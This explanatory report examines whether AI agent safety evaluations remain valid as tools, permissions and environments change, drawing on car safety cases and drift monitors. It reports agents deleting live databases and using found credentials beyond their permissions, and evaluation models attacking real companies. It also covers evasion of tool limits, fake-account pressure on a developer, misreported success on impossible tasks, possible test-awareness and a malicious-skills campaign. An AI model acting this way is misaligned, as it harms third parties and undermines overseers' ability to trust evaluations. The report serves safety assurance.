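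Testers also assume that the agent will be able to do only what it could do during the test. A tool update can change this without anyone deciding to grant a permission. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, compared successive releases of 39 public MCP servers and found 1,197 changes to the arguments that tools accept. A developer would call 580 of these changes compatible because every old request still worked, but 412 of the 580 also allowed something new.

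Much of what they allowed was harmless, but by the team's count at least 76 changes added or widened an argument that decides what a tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. For example, one release of Desktop Commander let the agent choose the program that interprets its commands, so a rule written for the old interpreter no longer limited what could run. Most of the 76 came from two packages, so the count can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP servers in general. Among eight products that connect agents to such servers or scan them, the team found none that asks users to approve a tool again after its arguments widen, though it couldn't determine whether two of them do. If an update let the hospital's letter tool write to any address, the agent could send a patient's records outside the hospital, which no test case had given it the chance to do.

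An agent can also have wider permissions from the start than people realize. In April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment (a copy used for trials) at PocketOS, a car rental software company. According to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A list of the agent's intended permissions would not have included that token.

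Formal limits do not always hold either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude, the company's language model, used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

### Tasks, rules and people

Test tasks usually have a solution, but real ones sometimes don't. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) found that language models faced with unresolvable tasks kept trying, distorted the user's intent and misleadingly reported success. An agent tested only on solvable tasks could pass without ever facing the condition that triggers this behaviour. If a busier clinic with no urgent slots left started using the hospital agent, the agent might book an ordinary appointment and record it as urgent.

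Another assumption is that the rules and codes in force during the test still apply. There are few documented cases involving agents. The closest is from July 2025, when an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", a temporary ban on changes to live systems. Fortune (2025) took the account from social media posts by the user, Jason Lemkin, who lost data on more than 1,200 executives. The case is an imperfect match because deleting the database would have been wrong even without the freeze.

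New data codes may be less of a problem for a language model than they were for the imitation sepsis models, because a language model can read a code's description. But a fixed filter that selects records for the agent by code would fail just as those models did. Policy changes are harder for the agent to handle. If the hospital's guideline began to treat unexplained weight loss as urgent, the agent would still give those patients ordinary appointments, because it looks only for the laboratory's flag.

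If people checked the agent's work during the test, the result holds only if they keep checking as carefully. In December 2025 an outage hit an Amazon service that shows customers their cloud spending. Gizmodo, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro caused it by deleting and recreating a software environment. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it was reportedly working with an engineer who had broader permissions. Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and called this an access control issue. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

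Review can also weaken while the procedure stays in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In the invented hospital, suppose 40 of 1,000 letters contain a serious mistake, and a nurse who reads all 1,000 catches 36 of them. If she starts reading only one letter in ten, she will catch about 4, and about 36 mistakes will reach patients instead of 4.

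Finally, a test of one agent working alone assumes that no other agent is changing the same records. If the radiology department's agent began booking from the same calendar, the urgent slots might be gone before the hospital agent had finished reading a patient's record. Evidence on this kind of change is limited. During one of the incidents described below, Claude found user accounts in a real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left there. Anthropic is now adding settings with several agents to its evaluations.

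### Four evaluations that reached real systems

The best-documented false assumption about an agent's environment concerns network access. Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can carry out cyberattacks, typically by having it find secret information on another machine in a fictional company's network. The testers assumed the exercises were sealed off, and the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access.

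The models did in fact have internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, and a misconfiguration that neither company knew about. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could search. In seven runs, four models harmed real organisations.

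| Model | Harm | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained control of another organisation's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with a nearly identical name and took its data; in one run it also deleted a user's account | In that run, the company's system stopped responding |
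| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It stopped after concluding that the company was real |

Anthropic looked for these incidents only after OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July 2026, that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have accessed the internet, and it found three of the incidents within a day. It was able to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

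The search relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained the incident with Opus 4.6, the earliest of the four, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass checked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

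A monitor that compared each week's runs with the previous week's might not have raised an alarm, because the assumption that the environment was isolated could have been false from the start. Someone had to test the connection itself. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

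An assumption about the models also failed. Anthropic had tested its models' behavior before release, but never in a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. In July the company thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after experiments on how the models had interpreted their surroundings, it also faulted the models for explaining away evidence and acting recklessly. Closing the network connection would have prevented the harm, but Anthropic would still not have known how the models behave when they encounter a real company.

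### Where the hospital comparison breaks down

A sepsis model has a fixed list of inputs, so a hospital can count how often each value occurs, but an agent reads letters, web pages and whatever its tools return. The order of its actions also matters. A task in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues offers the agent about 26 tools and takes about four calls. Four calls to 26 tools can form 26⁴, or about 457,000, different sequences, not counting differences in what the agent writes in each call. No test covers more than a small fraction of these. In one respect agents are easier to monitor than hospitals, because a program can compare the descriptions of their tools from one version to the next. The hospital staff in Boston began taking fewer swabs without any new version number to record the change.

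An agent's actions also change what it sees next, so it can take itself outside the tested conditions within a single run. Medical prediction models also affect what they see next, but through a doctor's decisions and over hours or days. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so, and it later turned to other organisations' machines.

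Long runs make such departures more likely. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking the agent outside the tested conditions. Over 2,000 actions, roughly the length of the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%.

Serious failures are much rarer for agents than missed cases are for a sepsis model, which is used on patients with sepsis every week. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful run. But the average is misleading because it includes runs in which internet access may have been blocked. The rate could be far higher among runs that met the dangerous conditions, so a test that recreated those conditions could need far fewer runs.

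The last difference is that someone may alter an agent's environment on purpose, whereas the new billing rules for sepsis were not written to fool a prediction model. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. Skills are packaged procedures that an agent can load and follow. The malicious ones stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials.

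An attacker can choose a change the monitor doesn't measure, so the monitor's record on accidental changes is a poor guide to how well it would detect sabotage. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, reports that MCP has no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. In a staged attack by Ameur and colleagues, a tool that changed its behaviour but kept the same published arguments got past every rule they compared.

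### Does good behaviour in a restricted test carry over?

Doubts about restricted tests predate today's agents. The philosopher John Danaher set out what he called the safety test objection to predictions of an AI catastrophe, which holds that rigorously testing an AI in a constrained environment before release should ensure that it is safe. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed. The reply, sometimes called the "context disaster" argument, starts from sampling. Random draws from one barrel support statistical conclusions about further draws from that barrel, but they support conclusions about a second barrel only if there is reason to think the two are alike. A test environment and the outside world may differ in ways that matter.

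One such change is the number of available actions. Let U measure how well an action serves the AI's goal, and V how well it serves people, with V = 0 for not running the AI. The AI picks the available action with the highest expected U. In the test, few actions are available, and the best of them for U also has a V above zero. After release, more actions become available, and the new best for U may have a V below zero, even though the AI's goal and its way of choosing have not changed.

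Suppose the hospital asks its agent to shorten the waiting list. In the test, the agent can only book appointments, which takes 20 patients a day off the list, and all of them see a doctor. After the test, an administrator also lets it close referrals, which could remove 200 patients a day without any of them seeing a doctor. An agent that pursued only a shorter list would have passed the test and would now start closing referrals.

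The original argument mostly concerned an AI that finds new options by becoming more intelligent, but a new permission or an open connection can also give an unchanged model new options. The Anthropic incidents partly fit this pattern. In a sealed exercise, hunting for the secret could harm only fictional companies, but with the open connection it could also harm real ones. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

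But the argument assumes an AI that tries only to maximise one quantity, and two of the models did not behave like that. The early Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to give up, and the research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The second example offers little reassurance, because the model usually carried on when Anthropic replayed that moment.

An AI may also behave well during a test because it expects to gain from passing. Yudkowsky compares this to a confidence trickster who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday wouldn't reveal whether he is honest, because an honest man and a trickster would both hand them over. Passing a test multiplies the odds that a system is safe by the ratio of a safe system's chance of passing to an unsafe system's chance. If those chances are 99% and 98%, the odds rise by only about 1%, but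 if an unsafe system would pass just 10% of the time, they rise almost tenfold.

Danaher found this line of thought alarming because it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could rule out a future betrayal. Yudkowsky accepts this for evidence from short-term outward behaviour, at least when the AI is capable of strategy, and recommends looking at other evidence, such as records of the AI's reasoning. Danaher's worry is a good objection to the view that any difference between test and use voids the test, since no test could then count for anything. Under the barrel argument, a difference voids the test only if there is a specific reason to think it matters.

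On that view, a passed test still counts if the agent had the same harmful options during the test as it has now, and an unsafe agent would probably have taken them. The hospital's test still covers the clinic for older people, where the agent has the same choices, but it provides no evidence about closing referrals, which the agent could not do during the test. If it had been able to close them and had left them open in 1,000 cases, that would be some evidence, provided that closing them would have helped it shorten the list.

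Removing options from an agent is safer than adding them, but it can still lead to unsafe behavior. Removing a tool that a task needs makes the task impossible, and the models in *Beyond Perfect APIs* began to mislead their users when tasks were impossible.

Passing a safety test is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell it is being tested. Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code during a separate evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but if the models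 behaved better because they recognized the test, they might behave worse wherever they see no sign of one.

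## Can the tested conditions be written down and checked directly?

Makers of self-driving cars already do this because regulators require it. They write down the conditions each car is designed for, called its operational design domain, and the car itself must check that it is still within them.

### How a car checks its own limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer sets the limits, but the car must be able to recognise conditions including rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road type and, where relevant, geographical area. It must check whether conditions allow its automated system to switch on, detect when one of them stops holding, and anticipate when it is about to leave them. When it reaches a limit, it performs a "minimal risk manoeuvre",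 in which it slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can. It may move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. This describes the original text, which the Commission has since amended.

At 50 km/h, stopping at that rate takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres, so a car that notices fog only once it is in the fog has already left its domain. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) describes how a car could look ahead. The car tracks the road environment, its own behaviour (such as its speed) and its own state (such as tyre pressure). From the data so far, D_t, it forecasts the values of these variables k steps ahead, G_{t+k}, and calculates the chance that they will fall outside the permitted set 𝒢:

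P(G_{t+k} ∉ 𝒢 | D_t)

The car issues a standard warning if this chance passes one threshold and a critical warning if it passes a higher one. With thresholds of 20% and 60%, for example, a 30% chance of fog that is too thick would produce a standard warning.

Such a check protects people only if several steps succeed. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which uses automated trucks as its example, treats exits from the domain as inevitable on open roads. It divides the claim that an exit is safe into three parts: the truck reads each condition correctly, determines from the readings that it has left its domain, and carries out the manoeuvre. A truck that misreads the conditions keeps driving. If a fault then occurs, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), it could be "a matter of luck" whether the vehicle can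 stop safely. Sharp limits are also a problem. If the domain ends at 90% humidity and the air is close to that, a vehicle could cross the boundary many times without detecting it.

The EU's requirements for these boundaries include no minimum detection rate, so approval doesn't show how often a car fails to detect that it has left them. A car can also be within every written limit and still meet something it cannot handle. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions. Limits on weather or speed also don't always match the limits of the data a model learned from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car made for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain,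 but the model may also cover some conditions inside the domain badly.

The same gap could exist in the invented hospital, which tested its referral agent on adult outpatients at one site. Those outpatients include pregnant women. If none of the 1,000 test cases involved a pregnant woman, the written condition includes patients the agent wasn't tested on, and a check of each patient's age and site would pass them. Statistical tests on the inputs might catch this.

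But some of an agent's conditions are easier to check than a car's. A program can read an agent's permissions or a tool's version number exactly, whereas a car has to infer fog from imperfect sensors.

### Safety cases that stay connected to live data

A list of conditions is useful only if somebody has argued that the system is safe while they hold. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three elements. The claim is a statement about the system that can be true or false, the evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the hospital agent, the claim might be that it delays at most 30 urgent patients per 1,000, and the evidence is the 18 delays in the test. The argument has to justify expecting next year to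 resemble the test, which depends on the assumptions that the laboratory's flag still means what it meant during the test, the booking tool still writes to patients, and the nurse still reads every letter.

The aviation, rail and nuclear industries have long used safety cases. Once engineers have checked a system against fixed requirements, the case largely stays the same until the next design change. Lee and colleagues argue that AI breaks this pattern, partly because many applications depend on another company's model, which may change without notice. The owners of these applications therefore can't freeze the configuration they tested.

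Car regulation now combines safety cases with monitoring. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully driverless systems in June 2026. A safety case is central to them, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under the draft, manufacturers must also monitor vehicles in service, report safety-relevant events to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards, according to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

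A dynamic safety case also ties individual claims to live measurements. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, calls these measurements safety performance indicators. Each indicator belongs to one claim and has a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim no longer holds. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as accidents. Leading indicators give earlier signs, such as a rise in the number of objects that a car's cameras cannot classify with confidence. The hospital could use delays as a lagging indicator and letters sent without a nurse's approval as a leading one.

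Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work through an example with a car that has to detect traffic cones around roadworks. They express confidence in a claim as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. With r successes and s failures:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
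- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The team raised the uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data. While the car drives, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones the detector missed in each video frame and records a violation if the share is too high. Frames without violations gradually strengthen the claim. A violation immediately moves belief to disbelief, a deliberate departure from the usual statistical method of adding new results to old ones.

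In the hospital agent's case, pooling new results with the test results would delay detection. After the laboratory switches to its new blood test, 6.8% of new patients wait too long, against a limit of 3%. But only 1.8% of the 1,000 test cases were delays, so the combined rate would not pass 3% until about 316 new patients had arrived, and about 21 of them would have waited too long. The hospital could react much sooner by judging each batch of 50 patients separately, but two delays would be enough to put a batch over the limit, which would happen by chance in about 23% of batches even if nothing had changed.

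The cone example ran in a simulator, where the program has the true position of every cone. A car on a real road doesn't have this information, so it would need another way to identify what its detector missed. Indicators that can be checked quickly are therefore much more practical. For example, a hospital can see immediately that a letter went out without approval, but needs weeks to learn that a booking caused a delay.

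According to *CUBICS* (2026), most runtime monitors report only whether a system has broken a constraint and give no probability of failure. It adds that a monitor may be unable to determine with certainty whether a condition such as rain applies. Rebuilding a whole safety case after every alarm is also expensive. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that traces an update or a persistent alarm to the affected parts of the case and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. In the hospital, the new blood test undermines the evidence on urgency but not the evidence that the agent writes accurate letters, so a partial retest might be enough.

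### Contracts in an agent's written procedures

Many agents follow skills, which are packaged procedures that mix ordinary language with code. Jiang and colleagues define a skill as including an applicability condition, which tests whether the skill suits the agent's goal and current observations. A change the agent can't observe, such as a booking tool no longer sending letters, won't make this condition fail.

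Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor called SkillGuard to find skills that have gone out of date, ideally before an agent relies on them. It uses environment contracts, which are checkable statements about what a procedure depends on in its environment. The difficulty is that a skill also mentions many things it doesn't depend on. For example, a change of version may break a skill that installs version 2.3 of a program, but it makes no difference if a comment just says that somebody wrote the skill while using version 2.3.

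SkillGuard therefore decides which mentions matter before it checks any of them. A conventional program first searches the text for 15 kinds of explicit mention, such as web addresses, version numbers and configuration files. A language model then adds assumptions that appear only in the prose and labels each one operational, if the skill relies on it, or incidental, if it doesn't. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records, each with four parts:

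c = (type, role, value, evidence)

The evidence is the passage of the skill that contains the value. A known change in the outside world has a similar record, d = (type, old value, new value, source). SkillGuard reports a violation when all of the following are true:

- The contract's role is operational.
- The contract and the change have compatible types.
- The contract's value matches the old value. Either one contains the other, or they share at least two meaningful words, or they share one such word and the types are compatible enough to make that convincing.

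Suppose the hospital agent's referral procedure produces these three records.

| Type | Role | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data field | Operational | lab_flag | "If lab_flag is set, book an urgent slot" |
| Service address | Operational | /booking/v2/slots | "Send the request to /booking/v2/slots" |
| Version | Incidental | 2.3 | "Written with booking manual 2.3 to hand" |

The laboratory's software supplier then renames the data field results.lab-flag to urgent_result and lists the change in its release notes. SkillGuard splits values at dots, hyphens and underscores, so it finds the words "lab" and "flag" in both the old name and the contract's value. The types also match and the contract marks the field's role as operational, so SkillGuard reports a violation and points to the sentence that needs correcting. Without that warning, an agent that read a missing field as "no flag"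 would give ordinary appointments to all 98 urgent patients in every 1,000. SkillGuard raises no alarm when the booking manual moves to version 2.4, because the contract marks the manual's version as incidental.

This example assumes that somebody has supplied a record of the change. Without one, SkillGuard checks operational contracts against public evidence, such as software package registries and responses from web addresses. A hospital's internal booking system has no public registry, so the hospital would have to write its own checks.

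### How well SkillGuard worked

Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 880 pairs, each consisting of a skill and a possible change. In 281 pairs, the change broke a contract. A language model generated 174 of these changes, and the team collected the other 107 from real software registries and release notes. Of the 599 control pairs, 49 had no change, 300 changed only formatting, and 250 changed values that didn't affect the skill. Human reviewers checked a fifth of all the pairs and corrected details in 14, but never changed the verdict on whether a contract had broken.

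| Method | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for outdated software versions | 11% | 10% |
| Comparing old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Checking every mention, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Contracts from a single pass by a language model | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with the best language model | 76% | 0% |
| Trial execution (simulated) | 100% | 0% |

SkillGuard raised no false alarms in the 599 controls, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 0.6%. A plain comparison of texts also avoided false alarms, so SkillGuard's advantage is its higher recall.

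The contrast with the 40% is inexact. If checks without contracts had raised false alarms on 40% of the 599 controls, there would have been about 240. With a recall of 30%, the checks could have caught at most about 84 of the 281 real changes, for a precision of 26%. But Fan and colleagues report a precision of 60%, so the 40% must come from a different mix of cases or a different calculation. It's still plausible that checking every mention causes many false alarms, since skills contain many links and examples that nothing depends on.

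Recall depended heavily on the language model that read the skills. Qwen3.6-Plus reached 76% and DeepSeek-R1 reached 62%, while the worst of the five models, Qwen3-235B, reached only 24%. None of them raised false alarms. Qwen3.6-Plus caught 32 of just 42 changes, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall is wide, from 62% to 88%. It had also proposed the invented changes in the benchmark, which may have made them easier for it to find.

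SkillGuard caught all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers but only three of five changes to data formats, which skills often describe in prose or sample output. The renamed field in the hospital example above is a data format change, so it falls in SkillGuard's weakest category.

In a harder, live test, Fan and colleagues recorded their verdicts on 49 real skills, then ran SkillGuard with no information about what had changed. At least one contract had broken in 22 of the skills. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, for a precision of 86% and a recall of 55%. Reviewers later decided that the two false alarms were also real changes. But one was a documentation page that had moved to a new address, a kind of change that Fan and colleagues elsewhere describe as possibly harmless, so the original 86% is the safer figure.

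An alarm from SkillGuard is therefore good evidence that a skill needs attention, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Of all the skills scanned, 45% were out of date, compared with 29% (10 of 35) of those SkillGuard did not flag.

Knowing which contract was violated also helps a language model repair a stale skill. The model succeeded in 2 of 20 cases when told only that the skill was stale, and in 25 of 32 when given the violated contract. A plain description of the change worked in 12 of 20 cases, which is not significantly worse than the contract. For the most part, a repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the skill and the old one was gone. In a hospital, a skill that passed this test would still be a new procedure that no safety evaluation had covered.

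### Running the procedure as a trial

The most direct check is to run the procedure and see whether it works, which software engineers call canary execution. It can find problems that don't appear in any text, because it tests what the tools do as well as what their descriptions say. If the booking tool kept its address and published format but stopped sending letters, SkillGuard would probably miss the fault. A trial booking would reveal it, provided somebody checked for the letter.

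The perfect score in the table comes from a simulation of trial execution in which Fan and colleagues assumed that every skill had a complete working environment. They treat the score as an upper limit. Such an environment needs every service the skill calls, valid credentials and suitable data. For the hospital, that means a copy of the record system with the current booking tool, a fictional patient and a way to stop trial letters from reaching real people.

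In the live system, a trial booking takes a slot from a real patient until somebody cancels it. A copy of the system avoids this, but it can fall behind the live system, and then the trial will pass only because the copy is out of date. A trial also covers only the cases that someone runs. A trial with one fictional flagged patient shows that the agent can still make an urgent booking, but it doesn't show whether real urgent patients still get flags.

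### When the checking tools are wrong

Every direct check relies on a tool to report the state of the world, and that tool can fail. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tests whether a computer is reachable. The agent's tool keeps a list that matches each computer's name to a network address. If the network reassigns the addresses, the tool contacts a different machine, gets a normal reply and reports that the original computer is reachable.

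RIVA uses two agents to check whether a cloud computing set-up still matches its written specification. One agent picks a property to verify, and the other finds a way to test it. RIVA reaches a conclusion only after testing the property in K different ways, on the theory that two different tools are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. With K = 2, RIVA might check the hospital's booking service by reading its log through the usual tool and then opening the log file directly.

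The team compared RIVA with a single agent on a benchmark of faults in cloud systems, where each task was to detect, locate or explain a fault. To simulate bad tools, they made one of two tools return nothing. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| System | All tools correct | Log tool faulty | Metrics tool faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
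| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a faulty tool, the average was 27.3% for the single agent and 50.0% for RIVA. But the single agent did about as well with faulty tools as with correct ones, so this gain is little evidence of resistance to bad tools. Faulty tools had a clearer effect on fault-locating tasks, where they cut RIVA's success from 40% to 20%. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of RIVA's gain with correct tools to dividing the work between two agents. But RIVA with K = 1 also has two agents and did no better than the single agent, which suggests that the second test of each property matters more.

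At K = 3, RIVA completed no tasks. The benchmark didn't offer three different ways to test the same property, so RIVA kept searching until it ran out of steps. A hospital with only one way to read a setting would have the same problem at K = 2. Two tools that draw on the same database don't count as independent, since an error in the database would affect both. An empty result is easier to distrust than a plausible wrong answer, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty.

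### A working procedure can still be unsafe

SkillGuard, RIVA and trial execution detect procedures or configurations that have stopped working as specified, but this doesn't establish whether a safety evaluation still applies. If the booking service moves to a new address, the agent's procedure breaks, but patients need not be harmed if the agent reports the error and a clerk makes the booking. If an administrator allows the agent to cancel appointments, every step of its procedure still works, but the evaluation no longer covers everything the agent can do.

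SkillGuard can't detect the second problem because it takes its contracts from the procedure, and a procedure for booking appointments doesn't need to mention cancelling them. For the same reason, it can't detect most tool updates that widen an agent's powers. A contract that checks only whether old requests still work would pass all the compatible changes that Ameur and colleagues counted, although most of them also allowed something new.

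The remedy is to also draw contracts from the record of the safety evaluation, including statements of what the agent could not do. For the hospital, the conditions of the original test might become these checks.

| Condition in the test | Direct check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The booking tool reserves the slot and writes to the patient | Book for a fictional patient and look for the letter | Failures that affect only some patients |
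| The agent cannot cancel appointments | Compare its permissions with the tested list, and try to cancel a fictional appointment | A password or access token that the agent finds elsewhere |
| Adult outpatients at one site | Check each patient's age and clinic | Kinds of patient that the test cases didn't include |
| Clerks who know the agent's limits | Check user accounts against training records | Clerks who have forgotten their training |
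| The referral guideline as it stood | Compare the current text with the tested text | Doctors who no longer follow the guideline |
| A nurse reads every letter | Require her approval before each letter leaves | Approval without careful reading |

A procedure would never supply a contract like the one in the second row. That contract would catch the administrator's change on the day it happened, rather than after a wrongful cancellation. But it would not have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, where the coding agent used a token it found in an unrelated file. A broader check would try the forbidden action by every route the testers can think of.

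Written conditions still need to be checked because they can be wrong. Anthropic found, for example, that its cybersecurity prompts described the models as having no internet access when they did have it.

Some known assumptions can be written down but not checked directly. The hospital could write "a flag means an 80% chance that the patient needs an urgent slot" as a contract, but no registry, permission list or trial booking can confirm it. The flag keeps its name and format after the laboratory changes its blood test, so the hospital would need to learn of the change from the laboratory or compare the flags with the patients' later outcomes.

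## Can a change be detected from inputs and actions, before outcomes are known?

The hospital doesn't learn which patients needed an urgent appointment until weeks after the agent books the appointments, but it has the patients' records and a log of the agent's actions immediately. A statistical monitor compares these records and actions with those from the safety evaluation and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain.

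### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test can check whether recent inputs and actions differ from those in the evaluation. It needs a reference sample from the evaluation, a window of recent data, a measure of the distance between them, and a threshold above which the distance counts as a change.

Suppose the hospital agent made 8,000 tool calls during its test on 1,000 cases. Of these, 70% read records, 25% drafted letters or booked appointments, and 5% searched the calendar for a free slot. In a recent week, the shares were 60%, 25% and 15%. One common measure of distance is the population stability index (PSI). If p is the share of one type of call in testing and q is its share in use, then

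PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

| Type of call | p | q | (q − p) ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| Draft a letter or book | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Search the calendar | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.110 |
| Total | | | 0.125 |

Reads and searches both changed by ten percentage points, but searches contribute seven times as much because their share tripled.

Even two samples from an unchanged process differ a little, so whether 0.125 is large depends on the sample sizes. With three types of call and no real change, the index stays below about 6 × (1/n + 1/m) in 95% of comparisons, where n and m are the numbers of calls in the two samples. If the recent week had 50 patients and 400 calls, and the other sample had 8,000 calls, the threshold is 6 × (1/8,000 + 1/400), or about 0.016, which is far below 0.125.

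That calculation treats every call as independent, but one patient with a long history can account for many calls. In the extreme case where each patient counts as a single observation, the threshold would be 6 × (1/1,000 + 1/50), or 0.126, and the same change would narrowly fail to raise an alarm. A permutation test avoids having to guess how much the calls depend on each other. A program keeps each patient's calls together, shuffles the 1,050 patients into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the index, perhaps 1,000 times. The monitor raises an alarm if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an index at least as large as the real one.

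An alarm would show that the mix of calls had changed, but not why. The calendar might be fuller, or an update might have made the search tool return fewer slots at a time. The index also cannot be calculated if a tool appears in only one of the samples, because the formula then divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. A simpler approach is to raise an alarm at the first call to an untested tool.

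### Telling old records from new

PSI works well for a few categories, but a patient's record has hundreds of fields. Testing each field separately can miss a change in how they combine. If the laboratory used to flag mostly older patients and now flags mostly younger ones, the number of flags and the overall mix of patients' ages could both stay the same.

One solution is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The hospital takes 200 records from the test and 200 recent ones, trains the classifier on half of each, and uses it to sort the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than chance, getting about 100 of the remaining 200 right. If it gets 120 right, something has probably changed, because guessing would get at least that many right only about three times in 1,000.

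Another solution is to reduce each record to a few numbers before testing. A model's own predictions can serve as those numbers, so any hospital that runs a prediction model already has them.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) tested these approaches on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, altered in known ways. The best method took a network trained to name what was in each image and compared its predictions on old and new images. It caught 19% of the changes from 10 new images, 47% from 100, 70% from 1,000 and 79% from 10,000. The classifier that sorts old from new caught 1%, 21%, 51% and 67% at the same sample sizes. It was weak on small samples because it has to use half the data to learn the difference before it can test for one.

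The average conceals large differences between types of change. The table gives the share that the best method caught.

| Change to the images | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only one class of image left, some of them distorted | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 30% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Strong noise | 17% | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Some images of one class removed | 0% | 7% | 40% | 70% |
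| Weak noise | 0% | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The change in the fourth row is the closest to one kind of patient becoming less common at a hospital. A clinic that sees 50 patients a day would need 20 working days to see 1,000, and even with that many patients, the method would have missed this kind of change more than half the time.

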